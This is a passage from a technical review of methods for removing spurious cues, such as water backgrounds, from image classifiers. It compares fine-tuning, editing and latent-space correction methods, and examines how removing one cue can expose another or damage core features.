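Outlining individual concepts may also help little more than outlining the whole object. When Elisha and colleagues replaced the concept masks with whole-object masks, ViT-B's accuracy fell from 26.1% to 24.1% on ImageNet-A and from 42.3% to 41.7% on ObjectNet. The two-point drop on ImageNet-A is no larger than an unexplained discrepancy in the paper, which reports 26.1% for the full method here but 24.1% in the test of the loss terms. The advantage of concept masks is clearer on ordinary ImageNet pictures, where they raised accuracy to 82.6% and whole-object masks reduced it to 80.3%.

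### Classes left out of the fine-tuning

Fine-tuning used no pictures from the other 500 ImageNet classes, so accuracy on those classes shows whether the effect extends beyond the listed concepts. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, averaged over four networks.

| Test pictures | Classes used | Classes not used |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | +7.3 | +8.0 |
| ObjectNet | +6.1 | +6.5 |
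| ImageNet-R | +4.5 | +2.5 |
| ImageNet-Sketch (drawings) | +2.4 | +0.8 |
| ImageNet-V2 (newer ordinary photographs) | +0.5 | +0.1 |
| ImageNet validation | +0.4 | +0.3 |

On the two sets of difficult photographs, the unused classes gained slightly more than the used ones. The networks therefore seem to have learned something general, such as giving less weight to the object's surroundings, and not only facts about particular classes. Some of the transfer may come from shared concepts, because fine-tuning a network on the wings and beaks of some birds trains it on features that other birds also have. The smaller gains on art and drawings suggest that more of the benefit there was specific to the trained classes.

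None of these tests measures reliance on a known cue. ObjectNet changes the viewpoint and pose as well as the background, so a higher score could reflect better recognition of unusual views. The fine-tuned networks' relevance maps also matched object outlines more closely, but the training rewarded nearly the same thing.

Elisha and colleagues deliberately allow context into their concept lists, and give "water" as useful evidence for "duck". This creates another problem for anyone trying to stop a bird classifier from relying on water. If GPT-4o-mini proposed water as a concept and Grounded-SAM found it often enough, fine-tuning would reward the network for using it.

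### Checking a repair with logical rules

An earlier method used readable rules both to find the cue and to check the repair. In *Tackling Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Ghosh, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained a concept predictor on the activations of a ResNet-50, then fitted several small rule-based models to imitate the network's predictions. Each model handles the pictures it can explain and passes the rest to the next, until together they cover at least 90% of the pictures. When the original network misclassified a waterbird as a landbird, the rule for that picture included "forest".

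Ghosh and colleagues then fine-tuned the network with *metadata normalisation*, which uses regression to estimate how much of each internal feature depends on the cue and subtracts that part. For example, if a forest background adds 2 to a feature, the step subtracts 2 whenever there is a forest. The regression must also account for the label, because otherwise it would attribute some of the difference between landbirds and waterbirds to the forest, and the subtraction would remove useful information about the birds.

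Finally, they trained a new concept predictor and new rules on the repaired network. The rules no longer included any backgrounds. The new rule-based models were 89% accurate for waterbirds on water and 91% for waterbirds on land, compared with 96% and 67% for the original network.

The absence of backgrounds from the new rules is weaker evidence than it appears. Ghosh and colleagues allowed a concept into the rules only if the predictor could detect it with a score of at least 70%. After the repair, every background concept scored below that, so no rule could contain one. The check therefore repeats the probe results, and a probe can miss information that the rest of the network still uses.

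The paper's accuracy figures also need caution. It reports 94.4% on the worst group for the repaired network, higher than the 91.9% that Kirichenko and colleagues got by training a ResNet-50 on a version of Waterbirds without the spurious correlation. For the rule-based models combined with the network that handles the remaining pictures, it reports a worst-group accuracy of 92.1% and an average of 90.2%. Worst-group accuracy can't exceed average accuracy on the same test set, so either at least one of these two figures is wrong or they were measured on different pictures.

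### What a graph could add to a list

| Method | Information needed | What is retrained | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GroupDRO | A group label for every training picture | The whole network | Labelling the training set |
| JTT | Group labels for a small validation set | The whole network | Two training runs, plus tuning |
| Last-layer retraining | A small set with equal groups | The last layer | Collecting the balanced set, then minutes of computing |
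| CBDebug | A person's or language model's marks on the learned concepts | All of PIP-Net, or the last layer of Post-hoc CBM | Reviewing 10–200 concepts |
| Concept-guided fine-tuning | Class names and labelled pictures | The whole network | Outlining concepts in 30 pictures per class |
| Rules and normalisation | Pictures with concept labels | The whole network | Labelling concepts and fitting the rules twice |

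A graph adds little when there are only two classes and one known cue. About a hundred labelled pictures are enough to identify the water directly, and both JTT and last-layer retraining can use them.

A graph becomes more useful when the same concept is core for some classes and spurious for others. Water is part of what "lakeside" means but not what "duck" means, so we can't simply delete it from a classifier with both classes. Enouen and Galhotra acknowledge that CBDebug can't handle this, because its marks apply to the whole task. Marking each pair of class and concept would solve the problem, but 1,000 classes and 200 concepts make 200,000 pairs. With a hierarchy, a reviewer could mark water as suspect once for "bird", and every kind of bird would inherit the mark.

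The links between concepts could also help prevent substitutions. The students saw only the concepts that the model had already learned, so they couldn't mark a background that it would start using later. If a graph listed bamboo, trees and forests as vegetation, a mark on "forest" could extend to "bamboo" before retraining. Filtering concepts by relation type, as ConBias could do, would also stop concept-guided fine-tuning from rewarding reliance on water.

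A direct test would be to run CBDebug twice on the same model, once with a reviewer's own marks and once with those marks extended through a graph. A third run should add as many concepts as the graph did, but chosen at random, because removing more concepts might help no matter which ones they are.

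## Testing whether the cue still matters or another has replaced it

After retraining a bird classifier to ignore water, a developer needs to know whether water still affects its predictions and whether it now fails because of another cue, such as boats.

### Better heat maps without better behaviour

A heat map of the parts of a picture that most affect the prediction provides a quick check. If the highlighted area has moved from the lake to the duck, the retraining seems to have worked. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) tested whether better maps come with better behaviour. They studied *explanation-guided learning*, a group of methods that use an outline of the object during training to steer the network towards it.

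Dembinsky and colleagues pasted items from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing, shoes and bags in ten classes, onto photographs. They planted one cue in each training set, either a coloured square in the corner, a type of background or a tint over the whole picture. The cue matched the label in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training pictures, compared with 10% by chance. They trained a ResNet18, a small convolutional network, and fine-tuned a vision transformer, then tested both on pictures with random cues. The table summarises the results for ResNet18.

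| Training objective | What it rewards | Accuracy with random cues | Share of the heat map on the item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | The right label when only the item is visible | Average gains of up to 4.8 points | Modest gains |
| Uncertainty | An unsure answer when the item is hidden | Rarely improved | No consistent gain |
| Invariance and Alignment | A heat map concentrated on the item | Average gains of at most 1.6 points | Average gains of up to 14 points |

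Dembinsky and colleagues don't count how often a better map came with changed behaviour, but their averages show that a better map is a poor guide to whether behaviour changed. Even the 1.6 points may be too high, because the researchers report each objective at the strength that gave the highest accuracy with random cues. They found the same overall pattern for the vision transformer, which had less room to improve.

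Another test ran the networks on pictures with only the item or only the cue. Sufficiency shifted ResNet18's reliance towards the item most clearly when the cue was the square or a strongly correlated background. It worked less well for the tint, which also covers the item and so remains when the background is removed.

A heat map can stop highlighting a cue that the classifier still uses, because many heat maps measure the effect of very small changes to the pixels. For example, if a network's score rises with the redness of a red square and then levels off, a small change to a bright red square has almost no effect on the score, but removing the square could still change the prediction.

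### The measure that should decide

The test for the target cue should measure how much the classifier relies on it, with counterfactual pairs that were not used in training. Worst-group accuracy is also useful, but it can rise while reliance stays the same. Alavi measured both on Waterbirds, and measured reliance by replacing the background behind each test bird and counting how often the predicted label changed.

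| Training | Worst-group accuracy | Predictions changed by a new background |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 74.1% | 13.1% |
| JTT | 80.6% | 12.9% |
| GroupDRO | 86.3% | 9.6% |
| Last-layer retraining | 92.2% | 8.4% |

JTT raised worst-group accuracy by 6.5 points, but almost as many predictions depended on the background as before. Accuracy on landbirds over water fell from 86.0% to 83.3%, but it should have risen if the classifier had relied less on the background. JTT seems mainly to have made the classifier predict "waterbird" more often.

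### How removing one cue exposes another

Suppose, using invented rates, that a bird's bill points to the correct class in 80% of training pictures, water in the background in 95%, and the presence or absence of boats in 90%. Suppose also that these features are independent given the class. Alavi's formula for a linear classifier then gives the bill a weight of $\log 4\approx1.39$, the water $\log 19\approx2.94$ and the boats $\log 9\approx2.20$. The score is the total weight of the features that point to the correct class minus the total weight of those that point to the wrong one. The classifier is right when the score is positive.

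If only the boats mislead, the score is

$$1.39+2.94-2.20=2.13$$

and the classifier is right. After retraining removes the weight on water, the score is

$$1.39-2.20=-0.81$$

and the classifier is wrong. The weight on boats hasn't grown, but the classifier makes a new mistake because the water no longer outweighs the boats. The table gives the scores for every combination when the bill points to the correct class.

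| What misleads | Share of training pictures | Score before | Score without water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither cue | 85.5% | 6.53 | 3.58 |
| Only the water | 4.5% | 0.64 | 3.58 |
| Only the boats | 9.5% | 2.13 | −0.81 |
| Both cues | 0.5% | −3.76 | −0.81 |

The lowest score has improved from −3.76 to −0.81, but the classifier now fails on 10% of these pictures, up from 0.5%. Removing the boats instead would cause the opposite problem, because the water alone also outweighs the bill.

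If boats appear mainly on water, the two features aren't independent, and the weight on boats can also grow during retraining. In a concept bottleneck model, "harbour" can replace "sea" in the same way. A developer who sees a new failure therefore can't tell from accuracy alone whether the second cue has become stronger or the first cue no longer offsets it.

### The Whac-A-Mole experiments

Li and colleagues found this pattern in many existing repair methods and called it a Whac-A-Mole dilemma. They compared four kinds of method on UrbanCars, where the background and a neighbouring object are both planted cues:

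- general ways of varying the training pictures, such as CutMix
- edits aimed at a particular cue
- methods that use labels for the cue, such as GroupDRO
- methods that infer the cue from early training, such as JTT

The table shows how far accuracy falls when one or both cues mismatch the car.

| Method | Background gap | Object gap | Gap for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
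| CutMix | −45.0 | −4.8 | −86.5 |
| JTT, after one pass through the data | −8.1 | −13.3 | −40.1 |
| JTT, after two passes | −23.3 | −5.3 | −52.1 |
| GroupDRO, background labels | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| GroupDRO, object labels | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| GroupDRO, both labels | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | −2.1 | −2.7 | −5.9 |

The clearest evidence comes from methods that are given labels for only one cue. Li and colleagues ran four such methods with each kind of label, and in all eight cases the gap for the unlabelled cue grew to between 1.2 and 3.9 times its size under standard training.

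At least one gap grew in nine of the 12 runs that used methods without cue labels. Three of those increases were under one point, which is only one or two pictures if each gap was measured on 250 test pictures. The figure of 250 is inferred from Alavi's reconstruction of the dataset with the official generator, which produced 500 test pictures per class.

JTT's results depended on when it collected the first network's mistakes. After one pass, the network's answers matched the background in 82.6% of validation pictures and the object in 60.6%, where 50% would be chance. After two passes, both figures were about 71%. The mistakes therefore revealed mostly the background at first and more about the object later.

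Li and colleagues describe a wider gap as greater reliance on the other cue, but the worked example shows that the gap can widen without it. In all eight cases with labels for one cue, accuracy when both cues mismatched was higher than under standard training, as we'd expect if the main change was that the first cue no longer offset the second. With CutMix, however, that accuracy fell from 28.4% to 10.1%, so CutMix either made the background more influential or weakened the car's own features.

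The evidence from ImageNet is weaker. After Li and colleagues retrained the last layer of a ResNet-50 on pictures with altered textures, adding a watermark raised its accuracy on cartons by 36 points, compared with 30 before retraining. ImageNet has only 50 validation pictures per class, so the six-point difference is three pictures. Some differences between pretrained networks were larger. A vision transformer pretrained on 3.6 billion Instagram pictures, with only its last layer fitted to ImageNet, had a background gap of −10.4 points, compared with −5.4 for the same design trained on ImageNet alone.

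Their remedy, *Last Layer Ensemble*, trains a separate last layer for each kind of edit, such as a changed background or a changed object, and one for unedited pictures. A small classifier estimates which kind of change a picture contains and weights the layers' outputs accordingly. On UrbanCars, the method reduced all three gaps and kept in-distribution accuracy at 96.7%. It needs no cue labels, but the developer must know which kinds of cue to edit.

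### What an incomplete set of edits can guarantee

In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi proves general versions of the worked example. An edit *covers* a cue if it makes the cue random in the training pictures. In his linear model, covering a cue reduces its weight to zero and leaves the balance among the other features unchanged. If the cue pointed to the correct class in some group, the model goes from right to wrong on that group exactly when the group's old score was positive but no larger than the cue's weight. In the bird example, the old score was 2.13 and the cue's weight was 2.94, so the model goes from right to wrong.

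Covering more cues can only improve the worst group's score, which is the core feature's weight minus the weights of all the uncovered cues. The classifier gets every group right once the core feature's weight is larger than the combined weight of the uncovered cues, so the edits don't have to cover every cue. If the boats had matched the class in only 70% of pictures, their weight would have been 0.85, and covering the water would have been enough.

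Edits can also go wrong. An image editor might turn a duck into a sparrow while changing the lake, and the automatic *validator* that checks the edits might accept the picture with the label "waterbird". Suppose the core feature is right with probability $p$ and the only uncovered cue with probability $\rho$. The share of such errors among the accepted edits must stay below

$$\delta^*=\frac{p-\rho}{2p-1}$$

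With $p=0.8$ and $\rho=0.7$, the limit is about 17%. If every cue is covered, we set $\rho=0.5$ and the limit rises to 50%. Covering more cues therefore also makes training more tolerant of bad edits.

The limit can disappear when a network trains until it fits noiseless data perfectly. In one simulation, a single bad edit among 1,000 examples reduced worst-group accuracy to zero. This happens only if the uncovered cue matches the label in every genuine training example, since even one exception restores some weight on the core feature.

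The proofs assume a linear classifier, equally common classes, and cues that are independent once the class is known. They also assume that every training picture has been edited to randomise all the covered cues at once. Alavi discloses that AI tools drafted the proofs and ran the experiments, and that another model checked the proofs. The main rule is easy to verify by hand and matched the direction of 99.4% of the accuracy changes in his simulations. When he edited half of the training examples, only 35% of the predicted losses occurred.

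### Tests on deep networks

Alavi then added four cues to pictures of cats and dogs: a corner patch, a tint, a border and a faint grating. Each matched the label 95% of the time. A ResNet-18 with standard training was 99.2% accurate on similar pictures but 0% on its worst group. He retrained it five times for each possible set of covered cues. Of the statistically significant changes in group accuracy, 97.6% went in the predicted direction. When the newly covered cue had pointed to the right answer and an uncovered cue was misleading, accuracy fell by 32.7 points on average.

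One prediction was that groups in which only covered cues were misleading would not change, but they lost 8.5 points. The animal was hard to recognise in these small pictures, and the classifier had been getting the right answer from the other cues.

The effect was smaller for real birds. Alavi pasted them onto real backgrounds and added a watermark that matched the label 90% of the time. Covering the background raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%, but accuracy fell from 97.3% to 93.5% on pictures where only the watermark didn't match the label. Covering both cues raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%. This ResNet-50 started from ImageNet weights, so it probably recognised the birds well enough to lose little accuracy without help from the background.

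Bad edits were more damaging. When the edits covered only the background and 5% of them changed the bird's class, worst-group accuracy fell to 63.4%, lower than with no repair. Alavi had predicted that training would tolerate 10% bad edits. After seeing the result, he corrected his formula to account for the small share of waterbirds, which lowered the limit to 3%. The new limit fits the data, but he hasn't tested it on a new dataset.

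### The PEEL procedure

The method that Alavi recommends is called PEEL, for Propose, Edit, Evaluate, Learn. It has five steps:

1. **Propose and edit.** Start with a list of possible cues, make an edit for each one, and use a validator to discard edits that seem to change the label.
2. **Evaluate.** Measure how far each edit moves the classifier's score, and keep the ones that move it more than harmless edits do.
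3. **Audit.** Check a random sample of accepted edits for each cue, and drop any kind of edit that may change the label too often.
4. **Learn.** Retrain with edits on every training picture and a penalty for predictions that change after an edit.
5. **Repeat.** Test the remaining cues again, and stop when none moves the score more than the harmless edits.

The harmless edits used for comparison must be similar in size to the real ones. When they were small changes in brightness or blur, the test was too lenient, and a version of PEEL wrongly confirmed 10 of 30 placebo edits, such as replacing one lake with another. Using placebo edits as the comparison reduced this to zero.

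The audit also needs to be large enough. Alavi checked 50 edits of each kind. Even if all 50 are good, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is 5.8%, above the 3% that training could tolerate when the edits covered only the background. Bringing the limit below 3% would take about 100 edits, all of them good.

On UrbanCars, PEEL reduced the background gap to −0.5 points and the object gap to −2.1. Accuracy when both cues mismatched was slightly above in-distribution accuracy. Swapping the background changed 1.0% of predictions, down from 22.9%. PEEL's worst-group accuracy was 94.1%, compared with 86.9% for last-layer retraining, the best competing method that used group labels. Alavi didn't tune the competing methods, and his JTT result on Waterbirds was about six points below the published one.

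These results also depended on the separate layers in UrbanCars, which make exact edits possible. For ordinary photographs, Alavi used an image generator. With generated edits, worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars was only 72.0%, still well above the 20.0% from standard training. On CelebA, the generated edits didn't help. Generated edits often left the cue in place. Only 14–43% of the accepted background edits changed the background to the other type.

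### Using the graph to build a cue profile

Alavi took his candidate cues from a hand-written list or from the classifier's mistakes, but a class–concept graph could supply them too. The developer would take every concept linked to the class, leave out those marked as core, and test the rest before and after retraining. The list should include cues that seemed unimportant at first, because stronger cues may have hidden them.

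*Inference Dynamics* shows how to make the test pictures. It uses three edited copies of each UrbanCars picture: one with a new background, one without the neighbouring object and one with both changes.

The results form a *cue profile*, a table of how much the classifier relies on each listed cue. This profile is calculated from the bird example. Unlike the earlier table of scores, it includes the 20% of pictures where the bill itself is misleading.

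| Measurement | Before | After removing water |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy with the training correlations | 96.7% | 90.0% |
| Change in score when the water cue is reversed | 5.89 | 0 |
| Change in score when the boat cue is reversed | 4.39 | 4.39 |
| Predictions changed by reversing the boat cue | 23% | 100% |
| Accuracy when only the water misleads | 80% | 100% |
| Accuracy when only the boats mislead | 80% | 0% |
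| Accuracy when both mislead | 0% | 0% |

The classifier used to give whichever answer at least two of the three features supported, but after the repair it follows the boats alone. A developer who tested only the water would conclude that the repair had worked perfectly. The new problem shows up in the number of changed predictions and in the accuracy when only the boats are misleading, but not in the score for boats, because the classifier's weight on boats is unchanged.

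A test that counts changed predictions can also miss a cue. In another of Alavi's experiments, eight cues all gave the same information, so reversing one rarely changed the prediction. A test based on changed predictions found no cues in three of five runs, while a test based on the score found all eight. A profile therefore needs both measurements.

Testing every combination of cues soon becomes impractical, since ten cues that can each match or mislead produce 1,024 groups. Testing them singly and in pairs takes only 55 comparisons, which may be enough if their effects are additive. This was true of the four cues on cats and dogs, where the effects of single cues predicted the accuracy of the other groups almost perfectly ($R^2=0.996$). However, those cues were planted separately. *MiMu* (2025), which describes a method for reducing transformers' reliance on several shortcuts, suggests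 that one part of an input can carry information from several cues, and leaves their interactions for future work.

### Cues that stay untested

A graph can't produce a test for a cue it doesn't contain. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* points out that standard evaluations confirm only that a model avoids known shortcuts. It adds that removing those shortcuts can push the model towards unknown ones. When Alavi covered four of his eight cues, accuracy fell by 42.4 points on pictures where only the other four misled. If a graph had listed just the first four, the profile would have shown four successful repairs but not this drop in accuracy.

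Some listed cues also go untested because nobody can edit them cleanly. Alavi's program suggested sailboats, harbours and branches as possible cues for birds, but his set of exact edits did not cover them. The profile should mark such cues as untested rather than score them zero.

The list also needs updating after retraining, when weaker cues may become visible. In one of Alavi's runs on birds with watermarks, the program detected the watermark only after he covered the background. A developer can look for such cues in the retrained classifier's new mistakes, then add any new concept to the graph and test it on both the old and new classifiers.

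## Testing for damage to other classes, features and predictions

A classifier can stop relying on water, pick up no new cue and still perform worse. If the part of the network that represents water also helps it recognise ducks' bills, weakening that part makes ducks harder to recognise, even in a wood. The clearest measurements of this damage come from studies of methods that edit a trained network's activations or weights directly.

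### How removing a cue can harm core features

*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2020) introduced Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC), which treats a cue as a direction in the network's activations. It can learn the direction from pictures with and without the cue, as a linear probe does. One version, P-ClArC, suppresses the direction each time the classifier runs and needs little or no training. Another, A-ClArC, adds the cue's signal to pictures of every class during further training, so that the cue no longer helps to predict the label.

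Let $a$ be a picture's activations, $v$ the cue's direction (with length 1) and $\bar z$ the mean activations of pictures without the cue. P-ClArC replaces $a$ with

$$a'=a-v\,v^{\top}(a-\bar z)$$

Every picture then has the same value along $v$, the average for pictures without the cue. If the classifier computes a score with weights $w$, the score changes by $-(w\cdot v)\,v^{\top}(a-\bar z)$. The score of a picture without the cue stays the same if its value along $v$ was already average, but often it wasn't when $v$ also carries information about something else.

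Take again the bird classifier with one activation for the bill and one for water, weighted 2 and 1.5, and suppose it answers "waterbird" when the score is above 1. Nearly all pictures without water show landbirds, so $\bar z$ is about $(0,0)$. The true direction for water is $(0,1)$. But most of the pictures with water also show a waterbird's bill, so the developer's estimate is $(0.6,0.8)$. **All the numbers are invented.**

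| Picture | Activations | Original score | True direction removed | Estimated direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duck on a lake | (1, 1) | 3.5 | 2 | 0.14 |
| Duck in a wood | (1, 0) | 2 | 2 | 0.56 |
| Sparrow on a lake | (0, 1) | 1.5 | 0 | −0.42 |
| Sparrow in a wood | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The original classifier gets only the sparrow on the lake wrong. Removing the true direction corrects this mistake and causes no others. Removing the estimated direction also corrects it, but the classifier then misclassifies both ducks. A developer who tested only landbirds on water would see the correction but not the new errors.

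In *Reactive Model Correction*, Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024) found this kind of overlap in trained networks. They added a green box to pictures of computer-generated birds and trained a network to associate the box with one of two classes. Birds of that class activated the "green box" direction even without the box. In skin pictures, pale skin and white patches activated the direction for "reflection", a bright spot of light. Pairing pictures with and without the cue doesn't fully solve the problem. The green box sometimes covered the bird's beak, so the paired pictures differed in two features.

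The estimate also depends on which pictures without the cue are used. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025) show in *Concept activation vectors* that this choice, which is often rather arbitrary, can strongly affect the direction. A developer should therefore repeat the edit with several sets of pictures without the cue.

*Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for separating overlapping directions. In CelebA, for example, the directions for "beard" and "necktie" overlap because both often appear in pictures of men. The method learns several directions together, with a penalty that grows as the angles between them move away from 90 degrees. The directions became nearly perpendicular and still separated pictures with and without each concept about as well as before.

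The penalty protects only labelled concepts. A class–concept graph could help by listing the core features of each class linked to the cue, so that the penalty can keep the cue's direction away from theirs. However, the penalty changes only the estimated directions, not the network. If the network represents water and bills in overlapping ways, making their estimated directions perpendicular won't separate them.

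### What latent-space correction costs

In *From Hope to Safety*, Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2024) compared ClArC methods on four datasets and three networks. They planted a cue in one class of each of three datasets: extra brightness in hand X-rays, a nearly invisible pixel pattern in skin pictures and a timestamp in ImageNet pictures. The fourth dataset was CelebA, where people with visible collars are less often blond.

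They also introduced RR-ClArC, which fine-tunes the network with a penalty on its sensitivity to the cue's direction:

$$L_{\text{RR}}=\big(\nabla_a f(a)\cdot v\big)^2$$

Here $\nabla_a f(a)$ shows how the output changes with each activation. The penalty is zero when a small step along $v$ does not change the output. The table gives changes in accuracy in percentage points, calculated from their results for the 12 combinations of dataset and network. RRR (Right for the Right Reasons) is an older method that penalises sensitivity to marked areas of the image.

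| Method | Mean change with the cue | Mean change on clean pictures | Largest fall on clean pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-ClArC | +3.1 | −11.4 | −64.5 |
| A-ClArC | +11.0 | −1.7 | −6.5 |
| RRR | +7.1 | −0.6 | −3.1 |
| RR-ClArC | +18.7 | −1.8 | −5.5 |

P-ClArC lowered clean accuracy by 13 to 65 points in four cases and changed it by 1.1 points or less in the other eight, so its average mostly reflects those four. With P-ClArC, EfficientNet-B0's clean accuracy fell from 84.2% to 19.7% on skin pictures but rose by 0.2 points on ImageNet. A method therefore needs to be tested on each dataset, even if it did no harm on another.

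With RR-ClArC, EfficientNet-B0's accuracy on clean CelebA pictures fell from 96.6% to 92.0%, so its error rate more than doubled. Dreyer and colleagues conclude that the method does not significantly hurt accuracy on clean pictures, which is too generous for some of the results, including this one.

Their ImageNet experiment also shows that average accuracy can hide damage to particular classes. P-ClArC lowered the clean accuracy of a VGG-16 network by only 0.4 points, but accuracy fell significantly on a group of classes including "digital clock" and "scoreboard". Recognizing these classes requires features that resemble a timestamp. If 1,000 classes are equally common, a fall of 50 points in one of them lowers average accuracy by only 0.05 points.

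Dreyer and colleagues found the classes at risk by adding a timestamp to pictures and noting which class scores rose most. RR-ClArC can apply its penalty to a single class. When they applied it only to "tench", a kind of fish, the network kept its accuracy on the timestamp-related classes. A knowledge graph with edges such as "digital clock – displays – digits" could help choose which classes to exempt from the penalty and which to test afterwards.

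### Suppressing the cue only under set conditions

Another way to limit the damage is to correct only some predictions. Bareeva and colleagues give the example of a horse classifier that relies on the striped hurdles in show-jumping pictures. Suppressing stripes in every prediction would make zebras harder to recognise. Their method, R-ClArC, can apply P-ClArC only if the network predicts a class associated with the cue, only if a detector finds the cue in the picture, or only if both are true.

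They tested it on skin pictures with three naturally occurring cues: plasters, skin markers and reflections. The table shows accuracy on clean pictures and on a set with a reflection added to every picture.

| When the correction applies | ResNet18, clean | ResNet18, reflection | VGG16, clean | VGG16, reflection | EfficientNet-B0, clean | EfficientNet-B0, reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
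| Never | 83.3% | 50.1% | 79.5% | 20.1% | 85.3% | 57.9% |
| Always (P-ClArC) | 61.0% | 45.1% | 63.8% | 56.8% | 51.5% | 51.7% |
| Predicted class matches | 83.3% | 59.5% | 78.2% | 47.7% | 78.6% | 65.7% |
| Detector finds the cue | 83.0% | 46.2% | 79.2% | 27.6% | 83.5% | 59.8% |
| Both | 83.0% | 50.3% | 79.2% | 27.4% | 84.4% | 63.0% |

Constant correction lowered clean accuracy by 16 to 34 points and raised accuracy with reflections only for VGG16. Requiring both conditions limited the loss to at most 0.9 points, but the gains with reflections were only 0.2, 7.3 and 5.1 points. Using the class condition alone gave larger gains but lowered clean accuracy by 6.7 points for EfficientNet-B0. So part of the reduction in harm comes from correcting less often.

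The bird pictures show this more clearly. Bareeva and colleagues put the green box in a third of the class A training pictures and relabeled those pictures as class B. All the test pictures with a box show class A birds.

| Network and correction | Clean pictures | Pictures with a box |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, none | 98.8% | 12.1% |
| ResNet18, always | 40.1% | 100.0% |
| ResNet18, both conditions | 97.6% | 97.0% |
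| VGG16, none | 98.8% | 27.3% |
| VGG16, always | 59.9% | 0.0% |
| VGG16, both conditions | 98.8% | 27.3% |

With both conditions, ResNet18 recovered almost completely and lost only 1.2 points on clean pictures. VGG16 lost nothing on clean pictures. As in an earlier case, its heat map improved, with the share on the box falling by half from 22.7% to 11.3%, but its accuracy with the box did not.

The 100% score for ResNet18 under constant correction is misleading. Its accuracy of 40.1% and F1 score of 28.6% on clean pictures are what a classifier would get by answering "A" every time. That answer is always right for birds with a box, because they all belong to class A. By the same calculation, the constantly corrected VGG16 seems to have answered "B" every time.

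### Muting sparse-autoencoder units

In *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues (2026) try to isolate the cue in separate units instead of suppressing a direction. They train a sparse autoencoder on the activations just before the last layer, calculate how strongly each of its units correlates with the cue in labelled pictures, and set the top 1% to zero. The autoencoder then reconstructs the activations, and the original last layer makes the prediction from them.

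The cue and the class must not be correlated in the labelled pictures. If every picture with water showed a waterbird, units that respond to bills would also correlate with water, and the method would mute them. Ahsan and colleagues avoid this by using equal numbers of pictures from all four groups, or pictures from one class with and without the cue.

With 25 labelled pictures per group, the worst-group accuracy of a ResNet50 rose from 67.9% to 83.3% on Waterbirds, and from 33.5% to 74.9% on a set of skin pictures where coloured bandages were the cue. Average accuracy across the four groups also rose, from 82.7% to 90.8% on Waterbirds and from 71.6% to 83.0% on the skin pictures.

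The study reports only these two measures, and the average can rise even if accuracy falls in some groups. For AlexNet on Waterbirds, the worst group rose from 20.2% to 41.2% and the average from 66.8% to 70.5%. The three groups that started with higher accuracy therefore averaged 82.3% before the edit and at most 80.3% afterwards. This loss is small given that each group has only 100 test pictures, but the reported average doesn't show it. The same calculation shows no loss for ResNet50.

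Accuracy stayed about the same until Ahsan and colleagues had muted more than 70% of the units. They see this as a sign that the method separates the cue from core features. It could also mean that many units carry the same information or contribute little to the prediction. Muting random units would help distinguish these explanations. It would also be useful to run the autoencoder without muting anything, because an imperfect reconstruction changes the activations for every picture, including pictures without the cue.

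### Changing a single weight

*Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization* (Hakemi, Akhtar and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that changes only one weight in the classifier. To choose it, the researchers copy the classifier and retrain the copy's last layer to recognise the cue, such as water backgrounds. They then find the weight in that layer that matters most for recognising the cue and least for anything else, and change the corresponding weight in the original classifier.

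If $w$ is that weight and $R$ is the sum of the squares of the other weights for the same class, the new weight is

$$w'=r\left(-\frac{R+1}{w}\right)+(1-r)\,w$$

The developer sets the strength of the edit by choosing $r$ between 0 and 1. For example, if a feature's weight is $w=0.5$ and $R=0.05$, the full edit ($r=1$) changes the weight to −2.1. An edit with $r=0.19$ brings the weight close to zero, and a stronger edit makes the feature count against the class. This may explain why too strong an edit made a different group the worst-performing one in the experiments.

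Changing one weight can change a classifier's behaviour a lot, because the classifier uses that weight for every picture. Hakemi and colleagues tested this with a network that labels handwritten digits as odd or even. They tried to remove its ability to classify individual digits, one at a time, and for most digits, accuracy on the others fell only slightly. They couldn't fully remove its ability to classify 3, probably because 3 shares most of its features with 8.

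On Waterbirds, the edit raised worst-group accuracy from 75.3% to 93.2%. The paper gives the gap between worst-group and average accuracy, so we can calculate the averages:

| Dataset | Worst group before | Worst group after | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 75.3% | 93.2% | 99.7% | 95.1% |
| CelebA | 48.8% | 84.9% | 95.9% | 90.3% |
| MetaShift | 62.1% | 78.3% | 72.9% | 78.4% |

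Average accuracy fell by about five points on two of the three datasets. The starting average of 99.7% for Waterbirds is higher than the 97.3% that Sagawa and colleagues found, so the true fall there may be smaller. For a vision transformer, the average fell by only 0.6 points on Waterbirds and 0.3 on CelebA, but its worst groups also had less room to improve.

The choice of $r$ also needs care. Hakemi and colleagues recommend stopping when the average falls too far or when another group becomes the worst. Checking whether another group has become the worst requires group labels for some pictures, although they list the method as needing none in their comparison.

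### Shortcuts in several layers

Edits near the output can also fix only part of the problem. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, divided networks into six blocks of layers and trained some blocks on data with a shortcut and the others on clean data, using three datasets and four network designs.

For example, a ResNet-18 trained on clean Waterbirds pictures misclassified 2.1% of clean test pictures. The error rate rose to 18.2% when the background matched the bird in nearly all the training pictures. Training only the last layer on clean data removed about two thirds of this increase. The remaining third, about 5.4 percentage points, came from core information that the earlier layers had not kept. Across all the datasets and designs in this experiment, 12% to 33% of the increase remained.

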